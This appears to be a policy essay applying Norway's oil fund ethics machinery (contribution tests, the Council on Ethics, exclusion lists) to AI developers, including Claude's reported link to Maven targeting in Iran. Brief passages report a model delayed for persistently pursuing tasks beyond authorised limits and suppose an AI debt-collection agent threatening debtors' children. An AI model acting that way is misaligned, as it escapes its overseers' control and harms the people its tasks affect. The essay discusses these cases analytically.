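A company's contribution to harm is easiest to judge when it builds surveillance technology for one place. In 2009 the Council recommended excluding the Israeli company Elbit Systems, which supplied surveillance equipment for the separation barrier in the West Bank. The International Court of Justice had already found the barrier unlawful, so there was little doubt about either the violation or the purpose of the equipment. In 2022 Norges Bank excluded Cognyte, another Israeli company, which had sold monitoring software to many governments, including some that persecuted their critics. A company can evidently be excluded even if its product also helps honest police forces.

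The Council has also considered serious violence that followed online hate speech. A social media company doesn't write the posts or commit the violence. The closest example in the Graver committee's report is a hotel where guests abuse children, where the committee asked whether a company makes the abuse easier or contributes through "improper passivity". Facebook conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from inciting violence on its platform in Myanmar. That is an admission of passivity, but the forward-looking test depends on what the company changed afterwards, and Norges Bank has never excluded Facebook's parent, Meta.

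### Owners and makers

Norway's reasoning has two links. The fund contributes to what a company does, and the company may contribute to what somebody else does. An AI developer doesn't need the first link, which required the bank robber example, because it makes the system itself.

When a developer trains or releases a model, it is acting directly rather than contributing to someone else's actions. If it trains a model that coaxes lonely teenagers towards suicide, or releases a model before testing it properly, it is in the same position as the dam's owner. By the Mestad committee's reasoning, it should answer even for harms that would not be serious enough to hold against a supplier.

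Timing also matters more for a developer than for an investor. Norway's test assumes that an investor can withdraw when the risk becomes unacceptable. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published for anyone to download. Before publishing the weights, it has to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

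The contribution test applies directly to what customers do. A developer that sells ordinary subscriptions to millions of people resembles the bank that lends for general purposes. One that sends engineers to fit its model into a single client's operation resembles the bank that finances the dam, because it can see the plans and set conditions. Unlike a bulldozer manufacturer that has sold its machine, a developer can often monitor use and cut off customers who break the rules, so it may have more control than either bank.

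The UN and OECD approach probably suits these customer cases better than an exclusion threshold. A developer can investigate, restrict a feature or refuse one type of task long before it has to drop the customer.

When a model acts on its own, it is harder to distinguish who did the harm from who contributed to it. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to collect debts and the agent threatens the debtors' children. Neither the customer nor the developer chose this, but the developer shaped the agent's behaviour in training, and so seems closer to the harm than the maker of an ordinary tool would be.

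### Claude, Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

The deaths and the military's use of Maven are the best-established facts. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, but it is unproven whether Maven proposed the school as a target or whether Claude played any part. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence,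 Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web (2026).

Few harms are worse than this one, but Norway's criterion concerns serious violations of people's rights in war, and a terrible mistake isn't always a violation. Much depends on whether the officers took the precautions that the laws of war require, and they probably didn't if they ignored warnings. The criterion on arms sales requires systematic violations, so a single strike would not meet it unless the same failings also affected the choice of the other targets.

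It was foreseeable that a system used at this speed would sometimes get a target wrong, even though nobody at Anthropic could have foreseen an attack on this particular school. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many officers can check targets at the same time, but the pace still leaves them less time to check each one.

How close Anthropic was to the harm depends mainly on the task Claude performed. If Claude summarised supply reports, Anthropic resembles the dam's cement supplier. If Claude ranked targets or matched coordinates to buildings, its part was essential and the link is close. Having Palantir between it and the military would not help Anthropic much, since the Council recommended excluding Caterpillar over bulldozers that reached Israel's army through the US government. Arguing that another company's model could have done the same work would not help either,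 because the person at the door contributed to the robbery even though the robber didn't need them.

Whether Claude was tailored to military use is a harder question. The Mestad committee assumed in 2020 that an AI model for identifying or selecting targets would probably be purpose-built for an autonomous weapon, and so would fall outside the exemption for dual-use products. It did not foresee that the military might use a general model much like the one that helps students with essays. Under the committee's wording, Claude looks like a dual-use product. But Anthropic announced in June 2025 that it had built versions of Claude for US national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. If Maven used one of these versions, the exemption would be much harder to claim.

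The committee wanted to add lethal autonomous weapons to the list of banned products, though the government's current list omits them. It regarded a weapon system as less problematic if AI only gathers intelligence and identifies targets while people make the critical decisions. By Amodei's account, Maven is such a system. That answers the charge that Anthropic supplied an autonomous weapon, but a company can also contribute to violations that people commit.

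What Anthropic did to prevent the harm also matters. It had refused to let the US military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but this restriction would not have covered a strike that an officer approved. Amodei did not know Claude's role, which makes a contribution harder to prove but also suggests that the company had no reliable way of finding out. The Mestad committee thought that where the risk of gross violations is high, missing information could help to make the risk unacceptable, particularly if the company was unwilling to answer. Military secrecy is a better excuse than unwillingness, but before a developer signs a contract to supply a targeting system, it can ask for the right to be told about serious errors.

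Under its old rules, the Council would probably not have recommended excluding Anthropic, because too little is known about what Claude did, but it would have had good reason to open a case. Its most useful questions would have been about the future, namely whether Claude still helps choose targets and what has changed in how people check them. Since Minab, developers that supply targeting systems can foresee such a strike, so a looser link to the harm is enough under the Mestad committee's test.

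## Independent ethics councils

Judging a case like Minab requires collecting facts from people who may have good reasons to withhold them, and then deciding what to do. Norway gave these jobs to different bodies. The Council on Ethics investigated companies and gave advice, while the Ministry of Finance, and from 2015 Norges Bank, made the decisions. This arrangement lasted until the government suspended the Council's advisory role in November 2025.

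### From a news alert to an exclusion

The Ministry appointed the Council's five members to four-year terms, from names that Norges Bank put forward. According to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*, the chair that year, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, had run the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro for a decade. The other members were a lawyer from the oil company Equinor, a professor of plant ecology, a former deputy governor of Norges Bank and a specialist in the law of war.

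The Bank's part in choosing the Council's members looks like a flaw, since the Council's job was to find fault with shares the Bank held, and the former deputy governor had once been responsible for the fund. But it doesn't seem to have made the Council timid. The Council advised excluding 17 companies in 2025 alone, and the rules also let it open cases on its own initiative.

The Council also had its own secretariat of nine people. The Ministry set the Council's budget at NOK 20.3 million, about one krone for every million kroner in the fund.

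Two commercial services scanned the news for the Council, one for products and one for conduct. The staff also searched databases on corruption, arms sales and conflict zones, received tips from organisations and individuals, and looked into industries where abuses seldom make the news. The Council assessed every company identified under the product-based criteria, but for conduct it chose the cases where the wrongdoing was most serious, the company was most closely connected to it, and it was most likely to happen again.

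The Council then questioned experts, sometimes hired consultants to inspect a factory or plantation, and wrote to the company. The rules gave the company two chances to reply. Early on, the Council had to explain which facts might count against the company and hear its side. Later, if the Council meant to advise exclusion or observation (a formal period of monitoring) because of the company's conduct, it had to send the company a draft for comment.

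In the Caterpillar case, as Tjøtta recounts, the company spoke with the Council twice. Caterpillar pointed out that it sold its bulldozers to the US government as civilian machines, that others fitted the armour, and that it could hardly keep track of them after delivery. The Council agreed that it is difficult to hold a manufacturer responsible for what buyers do with a standard product. But Caterpillar knew that these machines were going to Israel's army, and the Council had no doubt that the army often used them to destroy Palestinian property illegally. On 2 July 2025 the Council recommended excluding Caterpillar, and Norges Bank announced the exclusion on 25 August.

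Before excluding a company, the Bank had to consider whether it could do more by remaining a shareholder and talking to the company or voting at its meetings. The Bank then published its decision, and the Council published its reasoning. If the Bank chose a different measure from the one the Council had advised, it had to explain why.

### What came of the advice

Between 2015 and 2025 the Council on Ethics assessed more than 1,000 cases. It was in contact with about 60 companies a year and met around 125 in all. On its advice, Norges Bank excluded 88 companies and placed 23 under observation. The Bank took up another ten cases through engagement, meaning talks, votes and other uses of its rights as an owner. These figures, from the Council's ten-year review, leave out 65 coal companies that the Bank excluded without the Council.

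Of the 261 new cases the Council took on in 2025, it closed 174 without passing anything to the Bank, and only eight led to a recommended exclusion. Investigating the closed cases may still be useful, because much of an investigator's work is finding out that an allegation is weak or that the company is less involved than it seemed.

The Bank usually followed the Council's advice. It chose observation for seven companies that the Council wanted to exclude. Its ten engagement cases also departed from the Council's advice, because the Council had no power to recommend engagement. In total, the Bank chose a milder measure in 17 of 121 decisions (88 + 23 + 10), or about one in seven.

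The counts overlap a little. Two companies moved from observation to exclusion and probably appear twice, and a company that the Bank first engaged with may have moved to another group later. The share of milder measures was probably higher than one in seven in cases where the Bank had a real choice, since exclusions for tobacco or weapons were almost automatic and 13 of the 88 exclusions resulted from rule changes. The figures also leave out advice that the Bank never acted on. The Council issued recommendations on 19 companies in 2025, and the Bank has published its decisions on only eight. After the suspension, any advice still awaiting a decision counted only as information.

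The Council advises and the Bank decides, a division that drew opposite complaints. Goyer (2025), in *Hvor ansvarlig er Oljefondet?*, a report for a network of Norwegian development and environmental groups, objected that the Bank weighed the same factors as the Council, such as the gravity of the wrong and the chance of a repeat, with less expertise. Goyer would remove that power or give the Bank different grounds for its decisions, such as purely financial ones. Tjøtta thinks the Bank weighed too little itself. When its executive board excluded Caterpillar, the board said that it had not assessed every detail itself and had relied on the Council, which Tjøtta regards as shirking responsibility.

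Limiting the Bank to financial grounds would be a mistake, since it could then keep a company because the shares paid well. The overlap between the Bank's and the Council's roles makes more sense than Goyer allows. The Bank knows from its own dealings whether a company listens to shareholders. The Council was never responsible for the return, so it had no reason to be lenient with a profitable company. Because the Bank had to explain any departure from the Council's advice, readers could see whether it disputed the findings or merely preferred another remedy. According to NHH, the Gjedrem commission would separate the jobs more sharply by having the Council assess the risk and the Bank choose the measure.

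### What the Council could not find out

The Council says two problems came up in most cases: deciding whether a company was closely enough connected to the harm, and getting reliable information. More than half of the companies in the fund are in Asia, but they make up only 18 percent of its value. The news services that the Council hires concentrate on large Western companies because most investors care about those. A small Asian manufacturer could therefore probably do much worse things than a large American one before the Council noticed.

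This grew harder over the decade. The fund added companies from some Gulf states in 2015 and new classes of Chinese shares later, which exposed it to places with little public information and a higher risk of forced labour. In some countries the Council saw press freedom shrink and journalists and campaigners face more threats. Goyer notes that it had to avoid putting these people in more danger through its own inquiries. It sometimes could not send investigators to the factories where conditions were worst. The list of excluded companies therefore partly reflects where investigators could work, and a country's absence from it is weak evidence that companies behave well there.

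Since 2021 the Council has relied more on assessments of risk when it cannot obtain proof. India's Bharat Electronics and China's AviChina had supplied military equipment to Myanmar despite the coup there, and neither answered the Council's letters. The fund excluded both. Relying on risk assessments stops companies from benefiting by staying silent, but it also makes the fund more likely to exclude a company that could have cleared its name but did not try, perhaps because the fund's stake was too small to matter to it.

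The Council wasn't sure that its screening services covered the whole portfolio, so even in a simple case like tobacco, it might miss a small producer.

The Council's nine staff also had to watch about 7,200 companies, or 800 each. They worked on 395 cases in 2025, 143 of them about war and conflict, up from 21 two years earlier. The Council's plan for the following year, *Virksomhetsplan for 2026* (2026), kept the staff at nine but lent two of them to the Gjedrem commission for about half their time.

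AI might help ethics councils with monitoring. European Pensions' *Norges Bank strengthens coordination with Council on Ethics amid Israeli scrutiny* reported that the Bank planned to share its new AI-based monitoring tools with the Council. The Council expects AI to make information easier to gather but also easier to fake. If so, its staff will spend the time they save on checking sources.

Council members were also unsure how much evidence to require. The outgoing chair wondered in the annual report for 2022 whether the threshold for exclusion was too high, and wrote that members asked themselves this in every case. Goyer suspects they kept it high because they feared an avalanche of cases.

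### A jury in place of the experts

Tjøtta objects to the Council's method, so better information would not resolve the objection. In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal mocked Jesuit advisers for using fine distinctions to excuse nearly anything the rich and powerful did. Adam Smith later called this way of reasoning from case to case useless. Tjøtta makes the same complaint about the Council.

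Tjøtta's main example is Caterpillar. The Council generally did not hold makers of standard products responsible, but it made an exception for Caterpillar because the company knew where its bulldozers were going. Tjøtta writes that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta also supply Israel's army, directly or through others, and probably know that they do.

But this example counts partly against him. If the Council could justify any verdict, it could have found a distinction that spared the technology companies. The finance minister worried because he expected it to follow its own precedent. Reasoning from cases does constrain people, at least when they have published the earlier cases.

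Tjøtta also points to 2016, when Norges Bank excluded some 50 coal companies. Its written decision had 871 words outside the tables, about 17 per company, and only five of the companies had answered the Bank's letters. He rightly calls this mechanical, but the Bank was applying numerical limits without the Council's advice, so the episode has little bearing on expert judgment.

Tjøtta would replace all this with juries and abolish the written criteria. For each company that Norges Bank proposed to exclude, a new jury of twelve randomly drawn citizens would vote in secret. Ten votes would be enough to exclude the company, and the jurors would give no reasons. Following Smith, Tjøtta thinks that people sense right and wrong before they can explain it, and that the explanation is often an afterthought. Secrecy would protect jurors from harassment. Fifty coal companies would have required fifty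 juries, but he welcomes the expense because it would lead the Bank to prepare its cases better and bring fewer of them.

The idea has some appeal. The fund belongs to all Norwegians, and twelve people drawn at random would usually be more like them than a former chief executive and a former central banker are. Tjøtta is probably also right that many verdicts come before the reasons for them. But having to write the reasons down can still expose a bad verdict, and without them a jury would be erratic. Suppose 80 percent of Norwegians would exclude a certain company, and the jurors vote independently. The chance that at least ten of the twelve vote to exclude is

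66 × 0.8¹⁰ × 0.2² + 12 × 0.8¹¹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹² ≈ 0.56.

Two identical companies judged by separate juries would then get different verdicts about half the time (2 × 0.56 × 0.44 ≈ 0.49). Discussion would bring the jurors' views closer together and might make the verdicts more consistent. However, no jury could learn from an earlier one, because nobody would know why the earlier jurors voted as they did.

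When a council gives reasons, a company also learns what to change. In March 2025 the Council considered Toronto-Dominion Bank, whose American subsidiary had pleaded guilty to offences involving money laundering. It advised observation instead of exclusion because heavy fines had given the bank a motive to improve, and the bank had replaced staff and announced new controls. The bank could tell from this what the Council would look for next. Since 2015 Norges Bank has readmitted 20 companies on the Council's advice, after the grounds for excluding them no longer applied. A company would probably struggle to show that if the grounds had never been stated.

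Outsiders also use the Council's reasons. According to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*, the Council's work became a guide for hundreds of other investors, who can't do much with a vote published without reasons. Tjøtta could criticise the Caterpillar decision in detail only because the Council had published its argument.

The most serious weakness of his plan may be that Norges Bank would choose which companies go before a jury. The Bank is responsible for the fund's return, and if it preferred to leave a profitable company alone, nobody else could raise the case. Citizens might do more good by helping to choose the criteria, which depend on values, while people with time and training find out what a company in Myanmar did.

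### Ethics boards at technology companies

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five choices an AI company must make when setting up such a board: what it is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it gets. Technology companies have made these choices very differently, as the table shows.

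| Body | Who chose the members | Source of information | Staff | Force of its decisions | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's Council on Ethics, to November 2025 | Ministry of Finance, from Norges Bank's nominees | News monitoring, hired investigators, the companies | Nine of its own | Advice | Full recommendations |
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Google | None, as it never met | None of its own | Advice | Nothing |
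| Axon's ethics board, to 2022 | Axon | Briefings from Axon | Support from a university law centre | Advice | Reports on products |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta and the first co-chairs, later the board's trustees | Users' appeals, answers from Meta | Its own, paid by a trust that Meta funds | Binding on single posts, advice on policy | Full decisions |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Briefings from OpenAI | OpenAI's | Can halt a release | Summary of its advice in 2024 |

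Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 and shut it down about a week later. Many employees had objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender rights. Google had apparently wanted a range of political opinion, but it had given the members no specific question to answer, which left people to argue about who the members were.

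Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had more success at first. Its board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras in 2019, and the company agreed. Then in June 2022, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced plans to put Taser-carrying drones in schools. It had not consulted the board about the plans, and the board had recently advised against even a limited police trial of such drones. Nine of the eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Later that year it set up a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

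The resignations from Axon's ethics board achieved a result that the members' advice had not. But the members could use that leverage only once, and the body Axon had afterwards had a narrower task.

Meta's Oversight Board resembles a court. Since 2020 it has ruled on whether particular posts should stay on Facebook or Instagram, and Meta has to comply unless the law forbids it. But Meta may reject the board's advice on general policy. In January 2025 the company loosened its rules on hateful speech and said it would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States. The board later criticised the changes as hasty but could not reverse them, even though they affected far more posts than it could ever rule on.

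OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, has the strongest powers in the table. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can demand safety measures and stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' published safety policies and gave OpenAI 90 percent for having a board committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. The South Korean internet company Naver got the same mark, and no other developer scored above 25 percent. These grades are for written policies, so a committee could score well without ever stopping a release.

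In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the company acted on concerns from its researchers. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", having become more persistent at finishing tasks when OpenAI also needed to limit unauthorised behaviour. It is unclear whether the committee played any part. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show restraint. The delay suggests that safety staff at OpenAI can influence release decisions, but it is poor evidence that the committee works.

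### Why some boards last

An ethics council can last and influence decisions without binding power. Norway's Council could only advise, yet it kept its role for 21 years and persuaded the Bank in most cases. Its influence came from having a steady supply of specific cases and the right to publish a reasoned opinion on each. Meta's Oversight Board also has both. People who dislike a member can then argue with that member's decisions, and over time the body earns a reputation separate from its founder's, which Google's council did not last long enough to do.

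A less flattering explanation is that a council may last mainly because its decisions have little effect on the institution that set it up. Norway's Council and Meta's board mostly decided cases about one company out of thousands or one post out of billions. Axon's board broke up over a product that the chief executive had announced in public. The Norwegian government suspended the Council's role soon after ministers began to fear that it would turn to the largest technology companies, which make up a substantial part of the fund. There are too few such bodies to tell how much of their survival this explains.

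Schuett and colleagues also mention DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which oversees the company's human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A committee like this can influence a launch because it sees the system before anyone has promised it to customers. But its members work inside the company, and the public has little information about whether they have ever said no to a release.

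### When the council judges its own institution

The companies that Norway's Council investigated, such as Caterpillar, had no say in who sat on it, what it could spend or what happened to its advice. A developer that sets up an ethics board usually controls all three, even though the board is supposed to judge the developer's own conduct.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) concludes that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies cannot audit their own accounts and drug makers cannot approve their own drugs. The paper promotes its own method of outside evaluation, but the point seems right. The comparison with auditors suggests that evaluators can be independent even when the company pays them. Auditors stay reasonably honest partly because they can lose their licences or face lawsuits if they sign false accounts, whereas members of an AI ethics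 board risk little more than embarrassment.

A board inside a developer has one great advantage over the Council. It can get test results and talk to engineers directly, while the Council has to piece together what happened from newspapers and frightened witnesses. Schuett and colleagues suggest it could also receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who finds a flaw that managers want to ignore could then tell the board without leaking dangerous information to the press.

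A developer's ethics board only works if it has people who know what to ask for. Part-time members depend on employees for nearly everything they learn, and the company can reorganise those employees at will. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Norway's Council had less of this problem because its nine investigators took no orders from Norges Bank. A developer's board would need at least a few such people, with a right to see test results without a manager's approval.

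A weak board could also do harm. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they think the ethics board will catch what they miss.

An internal ethics board that blocks a developer's main model may cost the company billions, far more than Norway's fund usually loses by an exclusion, so the directors will press the board much harder to approve it. But the board also has more options than Norway's Council. It can ask for another round of tests, a slower launch or the removal of one feature. These requests are closer to engagement, which the Council was never allowed to recommend, and they probably give the board its best chance of being useful, since directors will accept a two-week delay far more often than a ban.

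The Council's pace also wouldn't suit an AI developer. Of the 395 cases the Council worked on in 2025, 70 dated from 2023 or earlier. An investor can wait that long because its stake is tiny and the company will still be there next year. A developer may release several models in the same time, so its board can't start an inquiry only when a model is ready. It would have to set the tests and passing marks months ahead, before anyone knows how much money depends on the result.

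## Lists of what a fund will not own and a developer will not do

Exclusion was the most severe outcome of a case at Norway's Council on Ethics. Norges Bank sold the fund's shares and bonds in the company, then announced the decision and added the company to a public list of companies the fund may not invest in.

Investors keep exclusion lists for different reasons. Some refuse to profit from a wrong, whether or not divesting changes anything. Others want to press the company to reform to get off the list. Still others want to send a signal that leads other investors, customers or governments to reconsider their positions.

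The Graver committee relied only on the aim of keeping clean hands. Selling a company's shares achieves that aim immediately but incompletely, because the fund may still own a bank that lends to the company or a utility that buys its coal. The aim also makes most sense if Norway regards the company's business as wrong. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) quotes the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, calling it "a paradox" that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent while its fund can't own the companies behind it. He has a point, but a country can tolerate something without wanting to profit from it. For example, cigarettes are legal in Norway, but few people conclude that the fund must own Philip Morris.

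### Coal by numbers

Most of Norway's conduct-based criteria depend on somebody's judgment of what is "unacceptable". The coal criterion depends on figures. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's guidelines, it applies to a mining company or power producer that meets any one of these tests:

- It gets 30 percent or more of its income from thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn.
- It bases 30 percent or more of its operations on thermal coal.
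- It extracts more than 20 million tonnes of thermal coal a year.
- It has the capacity to generate more than 10,000 megawatts of electricity from thermal coal.

The percentages, which date from 2016, measure coal's share of a company's business rather than the amount of coal it mines. The fund could therefore keep a mining giant that earned most of its money from iron and copper, even if it mined ten times as much coal as a small coal-only company that the fund had to exclude.

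A company could also get under the limit by growing. Suppose it earns 35 of every 100 dollars from coal and then buys a copper business that brings in another 20. Coal's share falls to 35/120, or 29 percent, even though the company hasn't cut its coal output. The government added the absolute limits in 2019 to cover companies whose coal operations are large but make up a small share of their business. Norges Bank used them the following year to exclude the mining groups Glencore and Anglo American and the German power company RWE.

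At the end of 2025, 65 coal exclusions were in force, more than under any other criterion. According to the Council on Ethics' *Work under the various criteria*, the Council's only role in them is to pass on what it finds in its own monitoring. Companies publish most of the figures needed for a coal case, so it can be made without testimony from frightened witnesses or a theory of how the company contributed to harm.

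The climate criterion, also from 2016, covers unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions but has no threshold. *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that the fund has excluded only four companies under it, all Canadian. The two criteria target different things, so the counts aren't strictly comparable, but a sixteenfold difference is hard to explain without the other criterion's threshold.

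A bright line like this is arbitrary near the cutoff. The fund can keep a miner that digs 19 million tonnes of coal but not one that digs 21 million, and a jump in the coal price can push a company over 30 percent of income even in a year when it digs less. The guidelines partly address this when the Bank considers readmitting a company, because it must then also look at the company's plans to cut coal or expand renewable energy. But this means the Bank has to judge those plans when the company has most reason to make promises.

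The Gjedrem commission would keep both criteria as they are but let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases. The Nordic Centre for Sustainable Finance told Tveitdal that this would weaken the climate requirements in practice. It would certainly make the coal rule less clear-cut.

### Getting off the list

Every year the Council reviews whether the grounds for each exclusion still apply. Between 2015 and 2025, the Bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice and readmitted 20. That ratio of nearly one in four is not a success rate, because some of the 20 were excluded long before 2015.

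Berle, He and Ødegaard (2025), in *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions*, give a better figure. Of the 189 companies that the fund excluded between 2005 and 2021, they found that 26, or 14 percent, had returned. Ødegaard (2025), in *Ansvarlig forvaltning*, sorted the reversals by cause: eleven companies had changed their products, seven had ended the activity, four had sold a subsidiary and six had other reasons.

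These causes differed considerably in their effects on the victims. The fund excluded Rio Tinto in 2008 over environmental damage from the Grasberg mine in Indonesia and readmitted it in 2019, after the company sold its interest. The mine kept operating under its other owners. The fund also readmitted Anglo American, which had spun off its South African thermal coal mines in 2021 into a separate company that continued mining.

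Texwinca, a textile company, came off the list because the business that ran two abusive garment factories had closed them. The closures ended the abuse, but the workers presumably lost their jobs. Atal, a Polish company that had employed North Korean labourers, came off the list after Poland confirmed that all North Korean labourers had left the country.

There are better examples. Two Thai shipping companies, Precious Shipping and Thoresen, stopped sending old ships to be broken up on beaches in Bangladesh. Walmart, excluded in 2006, had settled its outstanding labour lawsuits and begun certifying its suppliers by the time Norway's fund readmitted it in 2019. But Berle and colleagues point out that the threat of consumer boycotts over child labour could also explain the certification. Readmission therefore establishes that a company has cut its link to a wrong, but it is much weaker evidence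 that the wrong has stopped and almost no evidence that Norway's decision was the cause.

Companies excluded for their conduct are readmitted more often than those excluded for their products, which are usually harder to give up. Companies with poor environmental and social ratings when they were excluded are also readmitted more often, perhaps because the first improvements cost the least.

### Whether selling hurts the company

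Exclusion can put pressure on a company only if it harms the company. In theory, it does this by raising the company's cost of capital, the return that investors demand before they put money into a business. When many investors shun a share, its price falls, so the remaining investors earn more on each dollar and the company has to give up more of its future profits to raise money.

The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen replied that this effect must be small because investors who don't care about the reason will buy the cheap shares and push the price back up. The standard model of share prices, in which investors trade expected return against risk, gives a rough formula for what remains:

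extra cost of capital ≈ P × q/(1 − q) × w × (1 − ρ²)

Here P is the extra return that shares earn over safe investments, q is the fraction of invested money that belongs to investors who avoid the excluded companies, w is those companies' share of the stock market, and ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of other shares. The formula assumes that the excluded shares are about as volatile as the market. The effect grows with q because fewer investors are left to hold the shares. It shrinks as ρ approaches 1 because the excluded shares then add little risk that the remaining investors don't already carry.

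Take P as 5 percent, w as 3 percent and ρ as 0.8. Norway's fund owns about 1.5 percent of the average company it invests in, so let q be 0.015. Then

5 × 0.015/0.985 × 0.03 × 0.36 ≈ 0.0008 percentage points.

A company that raises a billion dollars would pay about $8,000 more a year. If investors with half the world's money joined Norway, the increase would be 0.054 percentage points, or $540,000 a year, which is still not enough to close many coal mines.

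By contrast, Berle and colleagues found that a portfolio of the excluded companies earned about 5 percent a year more from 2005 to 2021 than its risk would predict, and that the excess disappeared for companies that the fund readmitted. If these returns are taken at face value, exclusion made capital far more expensive for the companies.

But they found no evidence that Norway's decisions caused this. If the Bank's selling had depressed prices, the shares should have fallen in the two months before the announcement, and on average they didn't. The same companies seem to have earned unusually high returns in the two years before the fund excluded them, although that estimate isn't statistically significant. If a company could cut its cost of capital by 5 percentage points a year by getting off the list, far more than 14 percent would presumably have done so. The Council probably picks companies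 that many investors already avoid, or whose risks the models don't capture.

Event studies test the effect of the announcement itself by comparing a share's return around the date with the return predicted from the wider market. The difference is called an abnormal return. Berle and colleagues cite three earlier event studies, by Ayoubi and Enjolras (2020), Vaska Atta-Darkua (2022), and Nguyen and colleagues (2024).

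| Study | Period covered | Trading days around the announcement | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atta-Darkua, 2022 | 2004–2017 | 1 before to 5 after | −1.72% |
| Ayoubi and Enjolras | 2006–2018 | 1 before to 1 after | −0.99% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2004–2021 | 1 before to 1 after | −0.20% |
| Berle and colleagues | 2005–2021 | 1 before to 5 after | No significant effect |

Nguyen and colleagues also included companies that the fund only placed under observation, which may explain their smaller figure. *Can Publicly Disclosed Ethical Exclusions Change Ownership Structures and Firm Behavior?* reports that the three-day fall averaged 0.5 percent, with the strongest reactions to environmental cases and harmful products. Half of the excluded companies are worth less than about $6 billion, and a 0.5 percent fall takes $30 million off the value of a company that size.

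The fall doesn't seem to last. An earlier version of the research, *Corporate Ethical Behaviours and Equity Value* (Atta-Darkua, 2017), found an average loss of $65 million around the announcement, which the shares recovered within two weeks. A dip that short gives executives little financial reason to change a profitable business, though they may dislike the headlines.

*Are exclusions by large public investors effective in changing the behavior*, a 2025 conference paper, is less sceptical, arguing that exclusion by so large a fund can damage a company's reputation and its later ability to raise money. The damage to reputation seems more plausible, because it doesn't depend on a shortage of buyers for the shares.

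The evidence that exclusion works as a signal is somewhat better. Atta-Darkua found that endowments and pension funds cut their holdings in the companies that Norway excluded. All the larger Norwegian banks and pension funds follow the list, though the published lists of big foreign managers such as BlackRock differ from it. It is difficult to tell how many of these investors are following Norway and how many reached the same decision on their own, using the public information that the Council mainly relies on.

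### What the list costs Norway

Norges Bank Investment Management calculates the cost of the fund's ethical exclusions by comparing its benchmark for shares with the same benchmark without them. Since 2006, the product-based exclusions have taken about 3.51 percentage points off the cumulative return, mainly because the fund missed the gains on weapons manufacturers. The conduct-based exclusions have added about 1.10 points. Together they have cost 2.42 points, or 0.03 points a year.

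Shares make up roughly 70 percent of the fund, which held NOK 21,268 billion at the end of 2025, so 0.03 percentage points comes to about NOK 4.5 billion a year, or some NOK 800 for each Norwegian. Most Norwegians told pollsters they would accept a "little less" in returns to avoid human rights violations. This figure gives a rough idea of how much less, although the costly exclusions are mostly for weapons.

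The gain from conduct-based exclusions is odd, because Berle and colleagues found that companies excluded for their conduct did even better than other excluded companies. Part of the gap may be due to method, since the Bank uses each company's actual weight in the benchmark and includes the years since 2021, while the academics adjusted for risk. The past cost of exclusions is a poor guide to the future cost because it depends so much on how arms companies perform. The trade magazine IPE reports that booming defence shares have made exclusions harder for investors to justify, and that some have dropped all their screens while others have introduced stronger ones.

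The Bank also drops companies for financial reasons, when it thinks that corruption or pollution, for example, will hurt the share price. In 2025 it dropped 58 companies for such reasons and excluded ten on ethical grounds. The financial decisions have raised the return on shares by 0.01 percentage points a year since 2012. An owner can therefore avoid some bad companies without losing money, but only those whose conduct will eventually lower their share price.

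### Developers' lists

An AI developer's use restrictions are the counterpart of an exclusion list. Google published the best-known example in June 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later grew into the targeting system used in Iran. Google decided not to renew the contract, and it listed four kinds of AI application that it would not pursue:

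- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technology made mainly to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

None of these was a clear-cut rule. The item on overall harm had an exception where Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The new principles promise human oversight and due diligence in line with international law and human rights. Google had replaced a list of things it would not do with a promise to weigh each case, and outsiders can rarely show that a company has broken such a promise.

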